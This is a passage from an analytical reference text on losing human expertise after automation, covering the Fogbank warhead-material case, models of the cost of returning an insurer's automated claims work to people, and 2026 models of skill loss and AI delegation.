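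Teachers also run short sooner when the volume of work grows. An office of 100 needs ten teachers and an office of 200 needs 20, while turnover keeps reducing the number available. If volume grows at a rate g and staff leave at a rate q, teachers run short after ln(10)/(q + g) years. With turnover of 10 percent a year and volume doubling every ten years, this happens after about 14 years, compared with 23 without growth.

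### Fogbank

In one well-documented case, a US nuclear weapons programme had to restore a lapsed process. Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead that US Navy submarines carry on Trident missiles. The government keeps the material's composition and purpose secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the production facility, keeping only a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests.

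In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed the material Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the manufacturing process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. A 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76's nuclear components, gave the same explanation, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

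The NNSA knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the programme's highest risks. It therefore planned to build a new production facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, experiment in the pilot plant during construction, and develop a substitute material in case the relearning failed.

The NNSA carried out each part of this plan late or incompletely. The new facility was due to start in March 2005 but opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over which safety rules applied. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, so the site had lost its experience of building one. The pilot plant ran from 2000 until 2003, when the agency moved the money to other warheads, and resumed in 2004 with less work than planned. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had worked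 in nuclear tests and partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. It began an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but the first refurbished warhead still slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. The Navy, which had planned to start replacing its old warheads in April 2008, had to wait another year and replace ageing parts in the warheads it already had.

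Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* gives the impression that the agency spent $69 million on rediscovering how to make the material. GAO breaks the sum down differently:

| Expense | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the Fogbank production problems | $22 million |
| Developing the substitute material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited | $24 million |

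The last item included maintaining the skills of technicians who had nothing to assemble. The full cost of the reversal was higher than $69 million, because that figure is an overrun and excludes the planned cost of the new facility. The overrun was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that the NNSA estimated for the whole programme in 2009. The lost time was probably a bigger problem for the Navy than the extra cost.

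In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe" for Fogbank and described the difficulties as normal for any complex new production line. It accepted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work, and it considered the new material at least as good as the old.

GAO mainly criticised management, and the dates support this. The new facility opened around the spring of 2006, and the NNSA has said that it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. That gap is about the two years the agency had allowed for relearning. The programme was delayed by a year, the same as the facility's opening. So the NNSA estimated the relearning time fairly well, even with few records and almost no experienced staff, but it did not protect that time from the delay in opening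 the facility.

The Los Alamos article "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" traced the bad batches to a missing impurity. The new process cleaned a raw material more thoroughly than the old one had, which removed an impurity that the finished product needed. The original makers had apparently not known that the impurity mattered. If so, they could have written down everything they knew and still left it out.

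Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* cites the same article as evidence that the NNSA only needed to give Fogbank more emphasis. The group opposed proposals for new warheads, whose supporters had used the loss of Fogbank to claim that old designs could not last. Its argument is partly right, since the NNSA did recover the process. But "Code Blue" gave Fogbank top priority in 2007 and still missed the deadline.

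Fogbank is not a case of automation, because no machine replaced the people who made it. The losses of staff, records and equipment are similar to those in automation, but an insurer with automated claims would have advantages that the NNSA lacked, because it would still be handling claims every day and could check a recruit's decision against the AI's.

### Writing the expertise down

Recording what experts know before they leave may not prevent these losses. American weapons scientists tried this before the Fogbank programme began. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that laboratories in New Mexico and California were compiling an archive, the Knowledge Preservation Project, because scientists feared that the country would otherwise be unable to restart arms production in 10 or 20 years. Five years later the NNSA still lacked the knowledge to make Fogbank. One possible reason is that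 the archive recorded what weapons scientists knew, but a factory in Tennessee had made the material.

AI allows a stronger version of the same idea, because a system that has learned from thousands of an insurer's past decisions could hold far more than a manual and apply it to new claims. Catrinescu takes this possibility seriously and divides the work that needs judgement into two kinds. Some of it is common to many firms, and AI suppliers will gradually learn to do it from everyone's data. The rest depends on knowledge specific to one firm, such as the habits of its regulator or "the reasons a decision was taken in 2019", which no supplier can learn from other firms.

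Firm-specific knowledge gets into an AI system only if the firm's own experts use the system and the firm keeps and reuses their corrections. Catrinescu believes most firms don't keep them, because every deployment Catrinescu has seen discards corrections by default. The knowledge also goes out of date as products and rules change. Catrinescu assumes 3 percent of it becomes obsolete each year, so half would be obsolete after 23 years. The only data Catrinescu offers for this rate come from job advertisements, in which 37 percent of the skills requested changed between 2016 and 2021. At that speed, half would be obsolete in seven or eight years, though Catrinescu treats the figure as an upper limit.

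The simulation includes a shock in 2040, such as a new regulatory regime, that makes AI's knowledge useless for a quarter of the firm's work. On common work, AI's coverage falls from 74 to 49 percent and is back to 71 percent twelve years later. On firm-specific work, the recovery depends on whether the firm has always fed its experts' corrections into the system. If it has, coverage falls from 69 to 44 percent and recovers to 59. If it never has, coverage falls from 30 to 5 percent and stays there, because nobody is teaching the system how the firm now works.

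These results follow from the model's assumptions and nobody has observed them in a real firm, but the underlying argument is plausible. Engineers who wrote drawing software continued to draw, and a lathe keeps working even if nobody remembers how to shape metal by hand. An AI claims system, however, needs people who know how the insurer's current policies should apply, and the insurer has stopped training them.

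Expertise stored in an AI system also doesn't help an insurer much if it wants to stop using that system. If the insurer returns the work to people because its supplier has raised the price or a regulator objects to the AI's decisions, it may lose access to the stored knowledge at the same time. It would need the knowledge in a form people can learn from.

AI might help with the teaching if the insurer could still use it. Catrinescu cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those with an unrestricted AI assistant did 17 percent worse than the control group in a later exam without it. Those whose assistant withheld solutions and prompted them to do their own working did about as well as the control group. The careful design avoided the harm but did not improve exam results, so the experiment gives no reason to think that an AI tutor could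 shorten an assessor's training.

Old cases may be more useful than manuals for teaching judgement. McEntire suggested to Catrinescu that people could learn it as historians do, by reconstructing a past decision as it looked at the time, before the outcome was known. Software engineers have a large public collection of reports on past failures that would suit this method. An insurer has only its own files, and to teach from them it would have to keep each claim with the assessor's reasons and a record of what happened afterwards, including appeals and lawsuits. Files from the years after automation would show what the AI decided but contain no assessor's reasoning for a recruit to study.

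## A simple model of the cost of return and the length of the window

The cost of relearning a skill depends on just two rates, whereas losses of staff and records come in irregular steps. We can therefore use those rates to calculate whether lost skill alone would ever give an organisation a deadline for taking its work back. The calculations below are illustrations for the claims office, not published results.

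The model starts from the skill law in Lambiotte, in which an expert's skill is 1, unused skill erodes at the rate λA, and practice restores it at the rate λH. Lambiotte measures time by how often people reconsider using AI, so the yearly rates of 0.3 and 0.5 are assumptions made for this example.

### The output lost while people relearn

After T years of automation, a former assessor's skill is e^(−λA·T), which leaves a gap of 1 − e^(−λA·T) to an expert. The gap shrinks once the assessor returns to the work, and after t years of practice it is

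(1 − e^(−λA·T)) · e^(−λH·t)

An assessor with a gap of 0.3 produces 30 percent less than an expert. Adding up the gap over the whole period of relearning therefore gives the total output lost, which is the part of the reversal cost that comes from skill:

R(T) = (1 − e^(−λA·T)) / λH

The unit is the expert-year, or what one expert produces in a year. At a relearning rate of 0.5, an assessor loses as much output as if the original gap had stayed the same for two years and then closed at once.

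| Years of automation | Skill left | Expert-years lost per post | Cost for 100 posts | Expert-years lost per post if 10% of staff also leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 0.52 | $5.2 million | 0.66 |
| 3 | 41% | 1.19 | $11.9 million | 1.40 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.90 | $19.0 million | 1.96 |
| 20 | under 1% | 2.00 | $20.0 million | 2.00 |

The cost column assumes that an expert-year is worth $100,000 and that nobody leaves. The last column assumes that a recruit with no skill replaces each assessor who leaves. Departures then have the same effect as faster forgetting, because average starting skill declines at λA plus the turnover rate.

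The first year of automation adds about a quarter of the maximum cost of return, while the second decade adds only a twentieth. Early delay is therefore expensive, but an insurer that has already waited ten years would lose little by waiting ten more. Fading skill doesn't set a deadline, because an insurer with $20 million to spend could return the work to people at any time.

### Why the cost stops rising

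The ceiling of two expert-years is the amount lost while training a recruit who knows nothing about claims. The ceiling depends on the assumptions about skill. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model in which skill never falls below a floor. If former assessors always kept at least 30 percent of their skill, each would lose at most 1.4 expert-years while relearning.

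Under a different learning law, the lost output can have no ceiling. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models people as learning at a speed proportional to the skill they still have, so someone with very little left recovers very slowly. If relearning speed were 0.5 times skill times the remaining gap, the lost output would be λA·T/0.5, or 0.6 expert-years for every year of automation. Ten years of automation would then lead to a loss of six expert-years per post instead of 1.9.

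But an employer would not pay that, because it could train recruits instead. Catrinescu assumes juniors arrive with a skill of 0.2. Under the same learning law, a recruit who starts at that level loses about 3.2 expert-years of output before reaching full skill. A former assessor's skill falls to 0.2 after about 5.4 years, and from then on retraining the assessor costs at least as much as training a recruit. So the cost levels off under either law, as long as the insurer can find recruits and somebody can teach them.

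### The jump when the last teachers leave

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which novices learn by working alongside experts. What they learn is hard to write down, and nobody can verify that an expert has taught it, so it is also hard to buy under a contract. Only the most knowledgeable experts teach in this model, which is another reason the insurer may run out of teachers before it runs out of former assessors.

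With turnover of 10 percent a year, the insurer runs short of teachers after about 23 years. Suppose recruits can still learn from their own mistakes after that, but only half as fast, at a rate of 0.25. The ceiling, 1/λH, then doubles from two expert-years to four, and the cost of returning 100 posts rises from $20 million to $40 million. If recruits could not learn at all without teachers, the cost would be infinite.

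An insurer with a budget of $25 million can now afford to return the work to people only until the cost jumps. Turnover determines when that happens. The erosion rate doesn't affect the timing, because nearly all the skill is lost long before then.

The US Navy faced a deadline of this kind in the 1990s, when its shipyards were about to run out of submarines to build. Birkler, Schank and colleagues (1994), in *The U.S. Submarine Production Base*, compared stopping production and restarting it later with continuing at a low rate. They assumed that a shipyard would keep a small group of skilled workers during the gap and that each could train only so many newcomers. If construction restarted in 2001, the first submarine would take nine years to build instead of six and be ready in 2010, just in time to keep the fleet at 40 boats. A later restart would leave the fleet too small. Building three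 submarines a year instead of two would have moved the latest starting date by only two years, from 1999 to 2001.

This deadline came from the time needed to rebuild a workforce, not from money. Birkler and colleagues estimated that shutting down, maintaining idle yards and restarting would cost around $2.75 billion. But postponing construction also saved money, and over the period to 2030 the two strategies differed by less than $1 billion, which was within the margin of error. These were forecasts, and Birkler and colleagues warned that they knew of no recent restart of a dormant industry to check them against.

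Skill itself might also collapse suddenly. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people keep most of their unaided ability until they have delegated a critical amount of work, and then lose it quickly. Even an insurer whose staff never left would then have a deadline for returning work to them, though the first years of automation would add almost nothing to the cost of return. The paper offers no data for this prediction. According to the paper, a test would have to follow individuals, because a group average could hide the pattern.

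### A window limited by a budget

The simplest way to define the window of cheap reversal is by what the organisation is willing to spend. If it will accept a loss of B expert-years per post, the window lasts until

T = −(1/λA) · ln(1 − λH·B)

With a budget of $10 million for the 100 posts, B is 1 and the window lasts about 2.3 years. With $15 million it lasts 4.6 years, and with $20 million or more it never closes unless the teachers leave.

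This definition ignores what the insurer would gain from returning the work to people. A board that refuses to spend more than $15 million might turn down a return that would pay for itself several years later.

### A window limited by what a return is worth

The second definition concerns whether returning the work is still worthwhile. Suppose that the AI system matched an expert when the insurer automated, but its supplier has since raised the price or its decisions have become less reliable. After wages and licence fees, a year of expert work is worth 1 and a year of AI work is now worth b, which is less than 1. The insurer would gain 1 − b each year from having an expert in the post. *Managing the Human Fallback* separates how good an AI system is when it works from how often it fails, and b can fall for either reason. If a system is as good as an expert when it works but breaks down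 a tenth of the time, with nobody to cover for it, b is 0.9.

If the insurer keeps the AI, the value today of all its future work is b/r, where r is the discount rate. If the insurer returns the work to people, the value is 1/r minus the output lost while they relearn. Discounting makes that loss slightly smaller, because some of it lies in the future, so the divisor becomes r + λH. A return is worthwhile if

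(1 − b)/r > (1 − e^(−λA·T)) / (r + λH)

The left side is the total gain from having experts again, and it doesn't depend on how long the work has been automated. The right side is the cost of relearning, which rises with T. The two are equal, and the window closes, at

T* = −(1/λA) · ln[1 − (1 − b)(r + λH)/r]

With b at 0.9 and a discount rate of 0.1, the gain is one expert-year per post and T* is about 3.1 years. If the supplier raises its price in year two, relearning costs 0.75 expert-years per post, and returning all 100 posts leaves the insurer about $2.5 million better off. If the price rises in year four, relearning costs 1.16 expert-years per post and the insurer would lose about $1.6 million by returning the work, so it keeps a system that is worse than the assessors it used to have.

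With b at 0.95, the window lasts only about 1.2 years because there is less to gain. With b at 0.8, it never closes, because the gain is two expert-years and the discounted cost of relearning can't exceed 1/(r + λH), or 1.67. In general, the window closes only if b is greater than λH/(r + λH), which is 0.83 in the example.

Losing the teachers changes the result for b = 0.8. If recruits learn half as fast without them, relearning loses up to 2.86 expert-years, more than the gain of two. Returning the work is worthwhile until about year 23 but not afterwards.

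The same comparison limits how much an insurer can lose by missing the window. If keeping an inferior AI system would lose it more than the cost of relearning, returning the work to experts would be worthwhile again. Until the teachers leave, that cost is at most 1.67 expert-years per post, or about $17 million for the whole office.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes something similar without a formula. It describes a "reversibility threshold" past which rebuilding human expertise would take so much investment that institutions would rationally choose not to, but leaves open when they would reach it. The formula suggests that no organisation has a single such threshold. The same assessors with the same loss of skill could have a window of one year, three years or unlimited length, depending on how far the AI falls short of an expert.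 If b never falls below 1, as in the theorem of Banerjee and Singh, the insurer never wants its assessors back, so the length of the window doesn't matter.

Lambiotte reaches a bound of nearly the same form with a model in which people copy colleagues who seem to be doing better, rather than planning ahead as the insurer does. Those who give up AI may soon drift back to it. When success has very little influence on whom people copy, a population that has lost its skill returns to independent work only if b is below λH/(λH + d), where d is the rate at which people drift back. This rate takes the place of the discount rate, since both reduce the benefit of a skill that takes years to rebuild. The critical duration, which is how long AI must be superior before a population stays with it, is a separate question because adoption also takes time to spread.

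### How the rates change the window

The table shows T* in years for different values of b. Each row changes only the claims office rates described, and no row includes the loss of teachers.

| Change to the example | b = 0.80 | b = 0.85 | b = 0.90 | b = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never closes | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Skill fades half as fast (λA = 0.15) | never closes | 15.4 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
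| Skill fades twice as fast (λA = 0.6) | never closes | 3.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| People relearn twice as fast (λH = 1.0), or the discount rate is 0.05 | never closes | never closes | never closes | 2.7 |
| People relearn half as fast (λH = 0.25), or the discount rate is 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| The discount rate is 0.33 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The erosion rate λA changes how long the window lasts but not whether it closes. Doubling it halves every finite figure in the table. Because cognitive skills tend to fade faster than physical ones, the shorter windows are probably more relevant to assessors.

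Factories may lose ability even faster. GAO's *Production Rate Effects and Breaks in Production* gives an example of the Anderlohr method, which estimates how much learning a factory loses when production stops. The factory in the example loses about 31 percent in a six-month break. Roughly half of that loss comes from its workers, and less than two percentage points come from lost tooling and methods. If the loss continued at that pace, the yearly rate would be about 0.74, and the window at b = 0.9 would last 1.2 years. However, the percentages in the example are inputs that an estimator has to supply, and they describe a factory whose staff may have dispersed.

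The speed of relearning and the discount rate determine whether the window ever closes. Only their ratio matters, so doubling the speed of relearning has the same effect as halving the discount rate. If b is 0.9 and former assessors relearn twice as fast as recruits learn, as the research on savings suggests they might, the insurer could profitably return the work to them at any T. The limit would then be how many of them still worked there.

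The discount rate may depend on who makes the decision. Catrinescu uses 0.33 for a manager whose performance the firm judges over three years and 0.10 for a worker who thinks ten years ahead. At 0.33, the window for b = 0.9 closes after about one year instead of three. In year two, a manager could therefore decline to return work that the company's owners would want returned, even if both agreed on the facts about the assessors.

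Catrinescu also uses a single rate for learning and forgetting, 0.2 a year, which lies between the 0.1 and 0.3 in the earlier model that the paper extends. If both rates in the claims office equal 0.1, the window at b = 0.9 lasts 2.2 years, compared with 1.8 years at 0.2 and 1.7 years at 0.3. Faster forgetting shortens the window and faster relearning lengthens it, so the two effects largely cancel out. An employer therefore can't conclude that a skill's window is short just because the skill is quick to learn and quick to lose.

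The results are most sensitive to b when it is close to the threshold of 0.83. The window lasts 7.7 years if b is 0.85 and never closes if b is 0.83. An insurer is unlikely to know the value of its AI system to within two percentage points, so it would learn more from knowing which side of the threshold it is on than from an exact T*.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of rebuilding records and workflows. If rewriting the manual and the software costs a fixed quarter of an expert-year per post, or $2.5 million for the office, the window at b = 0.9 shrinks from 3.1 years to two. At half an expert-year per post, it shrinks to 1.2 years, and the window at b = 0.8, which never closes without this cost, closes after 7.7 years. "Never" in the table therefore means only that lost skill alone would not prevent a return.

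A firm in a hurry may also pay more for reasons unrelated to skill. *The cost of production breaks* (1987) models how an interruption raises unit costs even if nobody forgets anything, because the firm has less time left to produce and so runs into decreasing returns. An insurer that must clear a backlog by a regulator's deadline could face the same problem with fully skilled assessors.

The formula also assumes that the insurer knows b will never change again, but a price rise might be temporary, and AI systems may keep improving. Suppose the insurer expects the AI to match an expert again after five years on average, with the same chance of recovery every year. Adding that yearly chance, 0.2, to the discount rate in the formula accounts for this and shortens the window for b = 0.9 from 3.1 years to about one. An insurer that expects AI to improve quickly would therefore rarely gain from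 retraining its assessors, even soon after automating.

The model also leaves out competition. Competitors that still employ assessors make a return cheaper, but those that keep their AI systems may take customers from the insurer while its assessors are still slow, and those customers might not come back. The insurer's position is worse if every insurer uses the same AI supplier, because a price rise would then lower b for all of them at once and they would compete for the same few teachers.

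## Models in which reliance on AI and loss of skill reinforce each other

In the window formula, the insurer is one decision-maker that hands over all its claims on a single day. Many people instead decide task by task how much to leave to AI. A programmer who lets an assistant write most of her code practices less, so her own code gets worse relative to the assistant's, and she delegates more. Returning to unaided work then becomes harder for her, and she has less reason to do so.

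Three papers from 2026 put this loop into equations. Each tracks the skill, written s here, of one person or an average person, and their delegation p, the share of work they leave to AI. Both run from 0 to 1. All three models are bistable, meaning that the same AI can lead to either of two lasting outcomes, high skill with little delegation or low skill with heavy delegation.

The outcome a person reaches depends on their initial skill and delegation habits. On a chart of skill against delegation, the basin boundary is the line separating starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. A temporary change, such as a better AI system, can move a person across this line, and they may stay there after the change is undone, an effect called hysteresis.

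### Delegation that follows performance

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who repeatedly does similar tasks, gets feedback on them, and shifts work towards whichever of the two, person or AI, has been making smaller errors. The AI's skill is K, and the expected error of any worker is the squared distance from perfect skill:

ds/dt = s(1 − s) · [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δ·p·s]

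dp/dt = κ·p(1 − p) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − K)²]

In the first equation, skill rises with the tasks a person still does alone and decays with the tasks they delegate, with the decay having relative strength Δ. In the second equation, delegation rises when the AI's expected error is smaller than the person's and falls when it is larger, and κ sets the speed of these changes. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

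Huang and Vishnoi prove that this system has two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with full delegation. It also has a saddle point, where a person could in principle stay but from which almost any small change leads towards one of the two outcomes. At the saddle, skill equals the AI's skill and delegation is (1 − K)/(1 − K + ΔK).

With an AI skill of 0.5 and a decay strength of 2, the saddle point is at skill 0.5 and delegation 1/3. The person and the AI perform equally well there, so delegation doesn't change. The person practises on two thirds of the tasks and has half the skill left to gain, so the learning term is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The decay term is 2 × 1/3 × 1/2, also 1/3, so skill doesn't change either.

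The basin boundary is a single rising curve through the saddle. Anyone who delegates more than the curve's value at their skill level ends with no skill. Near the saddle, with Huang and Vishnoi's default speed of κ = 3, the curve passes through a delegation of about 24 percent at skill 0.4 and 43 percent at skill 0.6. (These values, like the other worked figures for the three models below, were calculated for this reference from the published equations.) Two people with skill 0.4 who delegate 22 and 26 percent of their work end up at opposite extremes. A person with skill 0.6 who delegates half of their work also loses all skill, despite starting out better than the AI, because their skill drops below the AI's before their habit of delegating weakens enough.

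### Why fixed delegation gives no trap

Suppose an employer fixes the delegated share at p and nobody can change it. Only the first equation matters then, and from any starting skill above zero it leads to

s = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

With a decay strength of 2, people who delegate a third of their work all end at skill 0.5, whether they began as novices or experts. If the employer cuts the share to a tenth, they all rise to 0.82, and they return to 0.5 if it goes back to a third.

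The trap arises only if more delegation slows learning and less skill increases delegation. The claims office meets only the first condition, because the insurer decided that its assessors would assess no claims. The former assessors lose skill, but they don't choose how much to delegate, so their own choices can't keep them from regaining it. Huang and Vishnoi's model fits more closely if the insurer lets its staff decide how much to use the AI.

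An organisation can also behave like the person in the model. If managers compare the error rates of people and AI every quarter and move work to the better performer, people make more errors as their share of the work shrinks, and each comparison favours moving more work to AI. The lowest-cost rule in Banerjee and Singh's model would have the same effect if human costs rose as people lost practice.

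The result depends on how people adjust. In this model, any lasting advantage, however small, eventually moves all the work to one side. But someone who likes part of the job, or who wants to stay able to check the AI, might stop at half. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe the type of behaviour that can occur and have not fitted it to real users. They find the same pattern in simulations with random errors in the feedback, with several skills, and with people who learn something by reading the AI's output. In the worst outcome, where a person delegates everything, this learning leaves them with a skill of about 0.17 instead of zero, given a learning strength of 1 and the other values as before.

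### Better AI moves the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill lowers the boundary at every level of human skill, so more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. When the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle point is at only 11 percent delegation. For any starting combination of human skill and delegation strictly between 0 and 1, there is a level of AI skill above which the person loses the skill. Overestimating the AI's skill has the same effect, because people delegate according to how good they believe the AI is.

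Better AI can also make the early gains last longer. Huang and Vishnoi compare a person who uses AI with an identical person who doesn't, both starting with less skill than the AI. The AI user may do better at first, but eventually the other person does better for good. This happens no later than when the person without AI reaches the AI's skill. For someone who starts at 0.4, that takes at most 0.7 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5, 5.1 if it is 0.8, and 10.9 if it is 0.9. (One time unit is roughly how long a beginner who works alone takes to multiply their skill by 2.7.) An employer that judges AI by current results could therefore see an improvement for most of the time its staff are losing the ability to work without it.

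The eventual loss depends on an assumption that favours people, which is that practice always brings a person to perfect skill in the end, while the AI's skill stays fixed below that. If the AI matched the best human, people would never overtake it, and quality alone would be reason enough not to return the work to them.

A temporary improvement in an AI can permanently change a person's skill. Suppose a person with skill 0.6 delegates a fifth of the work to an AI with skill 0.5, and is on course to reach full skill. The supplier then releases a version with skill 0.8 and later withdraws it. If the better version is available for two time units, the person still reaches full skill, but if it is available for three, they end with none, even though the AI's skill has returned to 0.5. The turning point comes after about 2.6 units. By then the person's skill has fallen only to 0.57, but delegation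 has doubled to about 40 percent, so testing skill alone would not have revealed the danger.

### How far back the boundary lies

Someone who has crossed the boundary can recover by delegating much less or by working alone for a while, but both become harder with time. In the table, a person starts at skill 0.5 and delegates everything to an AI of skill 0.5, with decay strength 2 and κ = 3.

| Time units with all work delegated | Skill left | Most work the person can delegate and still recover | Time units of working alone to regain skill 0.5 |
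|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 33% | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 15% | 1.4 |
| 2.2 | 0.20 | 7% | 2.1 |
| 5.1 | 0.10 | 2% | 3.1 |
| 51 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 5.6 |

The last two columns show what recovery requires. A person who has delegated for a short time can recover by cutting AI use to a modest share. After five time units, they have to stop using AI almost completely. The time they must spend working alone also grows, but more and more slowly, and delegating for 51 units instead of 5.1 less than doubles it.

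### Availability and prior competence

In Krakauer's model, what changes is how available the tool is, on a scale from 0 to 1, not how good it is. With the baseline values filled in, and a for availability, the equations are

ds/dt = (1 − p)(τ − s) − 1.2·p·s

dp/dt = 3a·f(s)·(1 − p) − (1.1 − a)·p

where f(s) = 1/(1 + e^(12(s − 0.5))) is the temptation to use the tool. It is weak for competent people and strong for others, falling from 0.92 at skill 0.3 to 0.08 at skill 0.7. The ceiling τ is how much of the tool's working a user can reconstruct, which Krakauer calls transparency. For a fully transparent tool it is 1.

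At an availability of 0.6, the model has two stable states, a competent one at skill 0.99 and a dependent one at 0.19, with an unstable point between them at 0.67. If availability rises to about 0.87, the competent state disappears and everyone falls to a low level of skill. The dependent state disappears only when availability falls to about 0.38. Between these two thresholds, which mathematicians call folds, a person's state depends on their past.

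The skill people have before they start using an AI tool also affects whether they become dependent on it. Krakauer simulated users who started with different levels of competence and little reliance, then looked for the availability at which they collapsed. The threshold was about 0.38 for people who had never learned the skill and about 0.87 for well-trained people. At the insurer, recruits who always had the AI could therefore become dependent at a level of access that experienced assessors would withstand. Availability has no unit, so these thresholds can't be converted into hours of access.

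Reducing access gradually is an inefficient way to recover skill. Suppose availability has been 0.9 and skill has fallen to about 0.06. Cutting availability to 0.4 permanently raises skill only to about 0.37. Removing the tool entirely for two time units and then restoring availability to 0.6 puts the person back on course for a skill of 0.99. A time unit here is how long someone working entirely alone takes to close about 63 percent of the gap to the skill ceiling. In these equations complete abstention is enough for recovery, provided the tool is transparent, although Krakauer writes that recovery takes "far more than simply abstaining from tool use". Recovery requires a short period without any help, which a person may never choose while help is available.

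For opaque tools, with τ below about 0.5, the model predicts that even experts lose their competence. Krakauer counts satellite navigation among these tools, and also language models when people accept their answers uncritically. But the simulation lowers an expert's starting skill to the tool's ceiling, because it assumes a user can't start above what the tool exposes. It also applies that ceiling to practice with the tool switched off. An assessor who learned the work from colleagues would keep that knowledge when a new system arrived, and could return to those colleagues to relearn it. The prediction that all experts lose their competence with an opaque tool therefore comes largely from how the model defines skill.

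The two folds also depend on how sharply temptation, f(s), falls as skill rises. The baseline steepness of 12 is an assumption. At a steepness of 6, temptation would fall from 0.77 at skill 0.3 to 0.23 at skill 0.7, and the model would have a single stable state at every level of availability, with no hysteresis. Bistability appears only above a steepness of about 6.1. Krakauer adds a cost of acquiring and maintaining skill, and finds that the folds also merge when this cost is high enough, so that skill declines smoothly as availability rises.

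Nobody has measured the steepness in working professionals. Krakauer rates the evidence that unused skill decays as strong, but the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect. The latter comes from pilots who fly by hand less, lose confidence and so rely on the automation even more. This loop reinforces itself, but it could still settle at a single level of reliance. As a direct test, Krakauer proposes raising and then lowering the same people's access to a tool to see whether their competence returns at the level of access at which it was lost.

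### A threshold near 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* combines the AI's capability K with a learning law in which people learn faster the more they already know:

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)(1 − p) − β·s·p

dp/dt = γ(K − s)·p(1 − p) + δ·p(1 − p)·P

Here α is the learning rate, β the forgetting rate and γ the strength of the response to the gap between AI and person. The small number ε, 0.01 in the baseline, lets someone with no skill start learning. The last term represents pressure from colleagues, whose average delegation is P. Full skill without delegation is stable when K is below 1, and complete dependence is stable for any K.

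The name comes from ecology, where enriching the food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey. The paper reports a similar sudden change in simulations of 100 people. Average skill stays above 0.80 as long as K, which is roughly the AI's test score divided by an expert's, is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when K is 0.85, 0.16 when K is 0.90, and 0.05 when K is 0.95. The paper places GPT-4, released in 2023, at the threshold for this drop.

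The equations have no threshold at K = 0.85. The human outcome disappears only at K = 1, where the saddle merges with it. The paper attributes the difference to random fluctuations that push people over the boundary early, but their starting point also matters. The simulated people begin with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate 10 percent of their work. At K = 0.85, the baseline values put the saddle at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation of 9 percent. The average person therefore starts on the dependent side of the boundary, with less skill and more delegation than at the saddle, and can become dependent without a random push. When the paper repeats the calculation for people who begin at skill 0.95 and delegate 2 percent, skill stays near 1 for every K below 1. The 0.85 threshold therefore depends on the starting population and would be higher for a more skilled one.

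The paper acknowledges that existing evidence supports its decay rates but not bistability or a critical threshold. As preliminary support, it cites one experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students with a restricted AI tutor did as well as the control group, and it describes those students as having recovered. But the experiment compared exam results across groups and did not track whether any student recovered. The result fits the simpler idea that students who practise learn more just as well as it fits a model with two stable outcomes.

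### Can people relearn after the AI is gone?

*The enrichment paradox* claims that the loss of a capability is practically irreversible. It puts the recovery time at about 1/(αε). With α at 0.05 and ε at 0.01, going from no skill to half skill takes 2,000 time units with all AI removed. The paper concludes that a society that delegated a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to get it back.

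The paper's own equation gives a much shorter time. With p = 0, it becomes

ds/dt = α(s + ε)(1 − s)

and the time from zero to half skill is

t = [ln(1/ε) + ln(1 + 2ε)] / [α(1 + ε)] ≈ 4.6/α

Recovery takes about 92 time units, less than a twentieth of the stated 2,000. The expression 1/(αε), which equals 100/α, is the time it would take to reach full skill if learning stayed as slow as it was at the start. Under the learning law, though, people soon learn faster as their skill grows. A separate sensitivity analysis in the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same ε, which also contradicts the 2,000.

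Recovery is slower than loss, but not by the "orders of magnitude" the paper describes. Under full delegation, a person loses half their skill in 23 units of time. The recovery time depends little on ε, because only its logarithm enters the formula. If ε were one in a million, recovery to half skill would take about 14/α, or 276 units.

These times can be compared with those for the claims office, because only the learning law differs and the baseline rates equal the office's erosion and relearning rates if ten time units make a year.

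| Years with all work delegated | Skill left | Years to regain nine tenths, claims office | Years to regain nine tenths, *The enrichment paradox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 22% | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 5% | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| 20 | under 1% | 4.6 | 13.0 |

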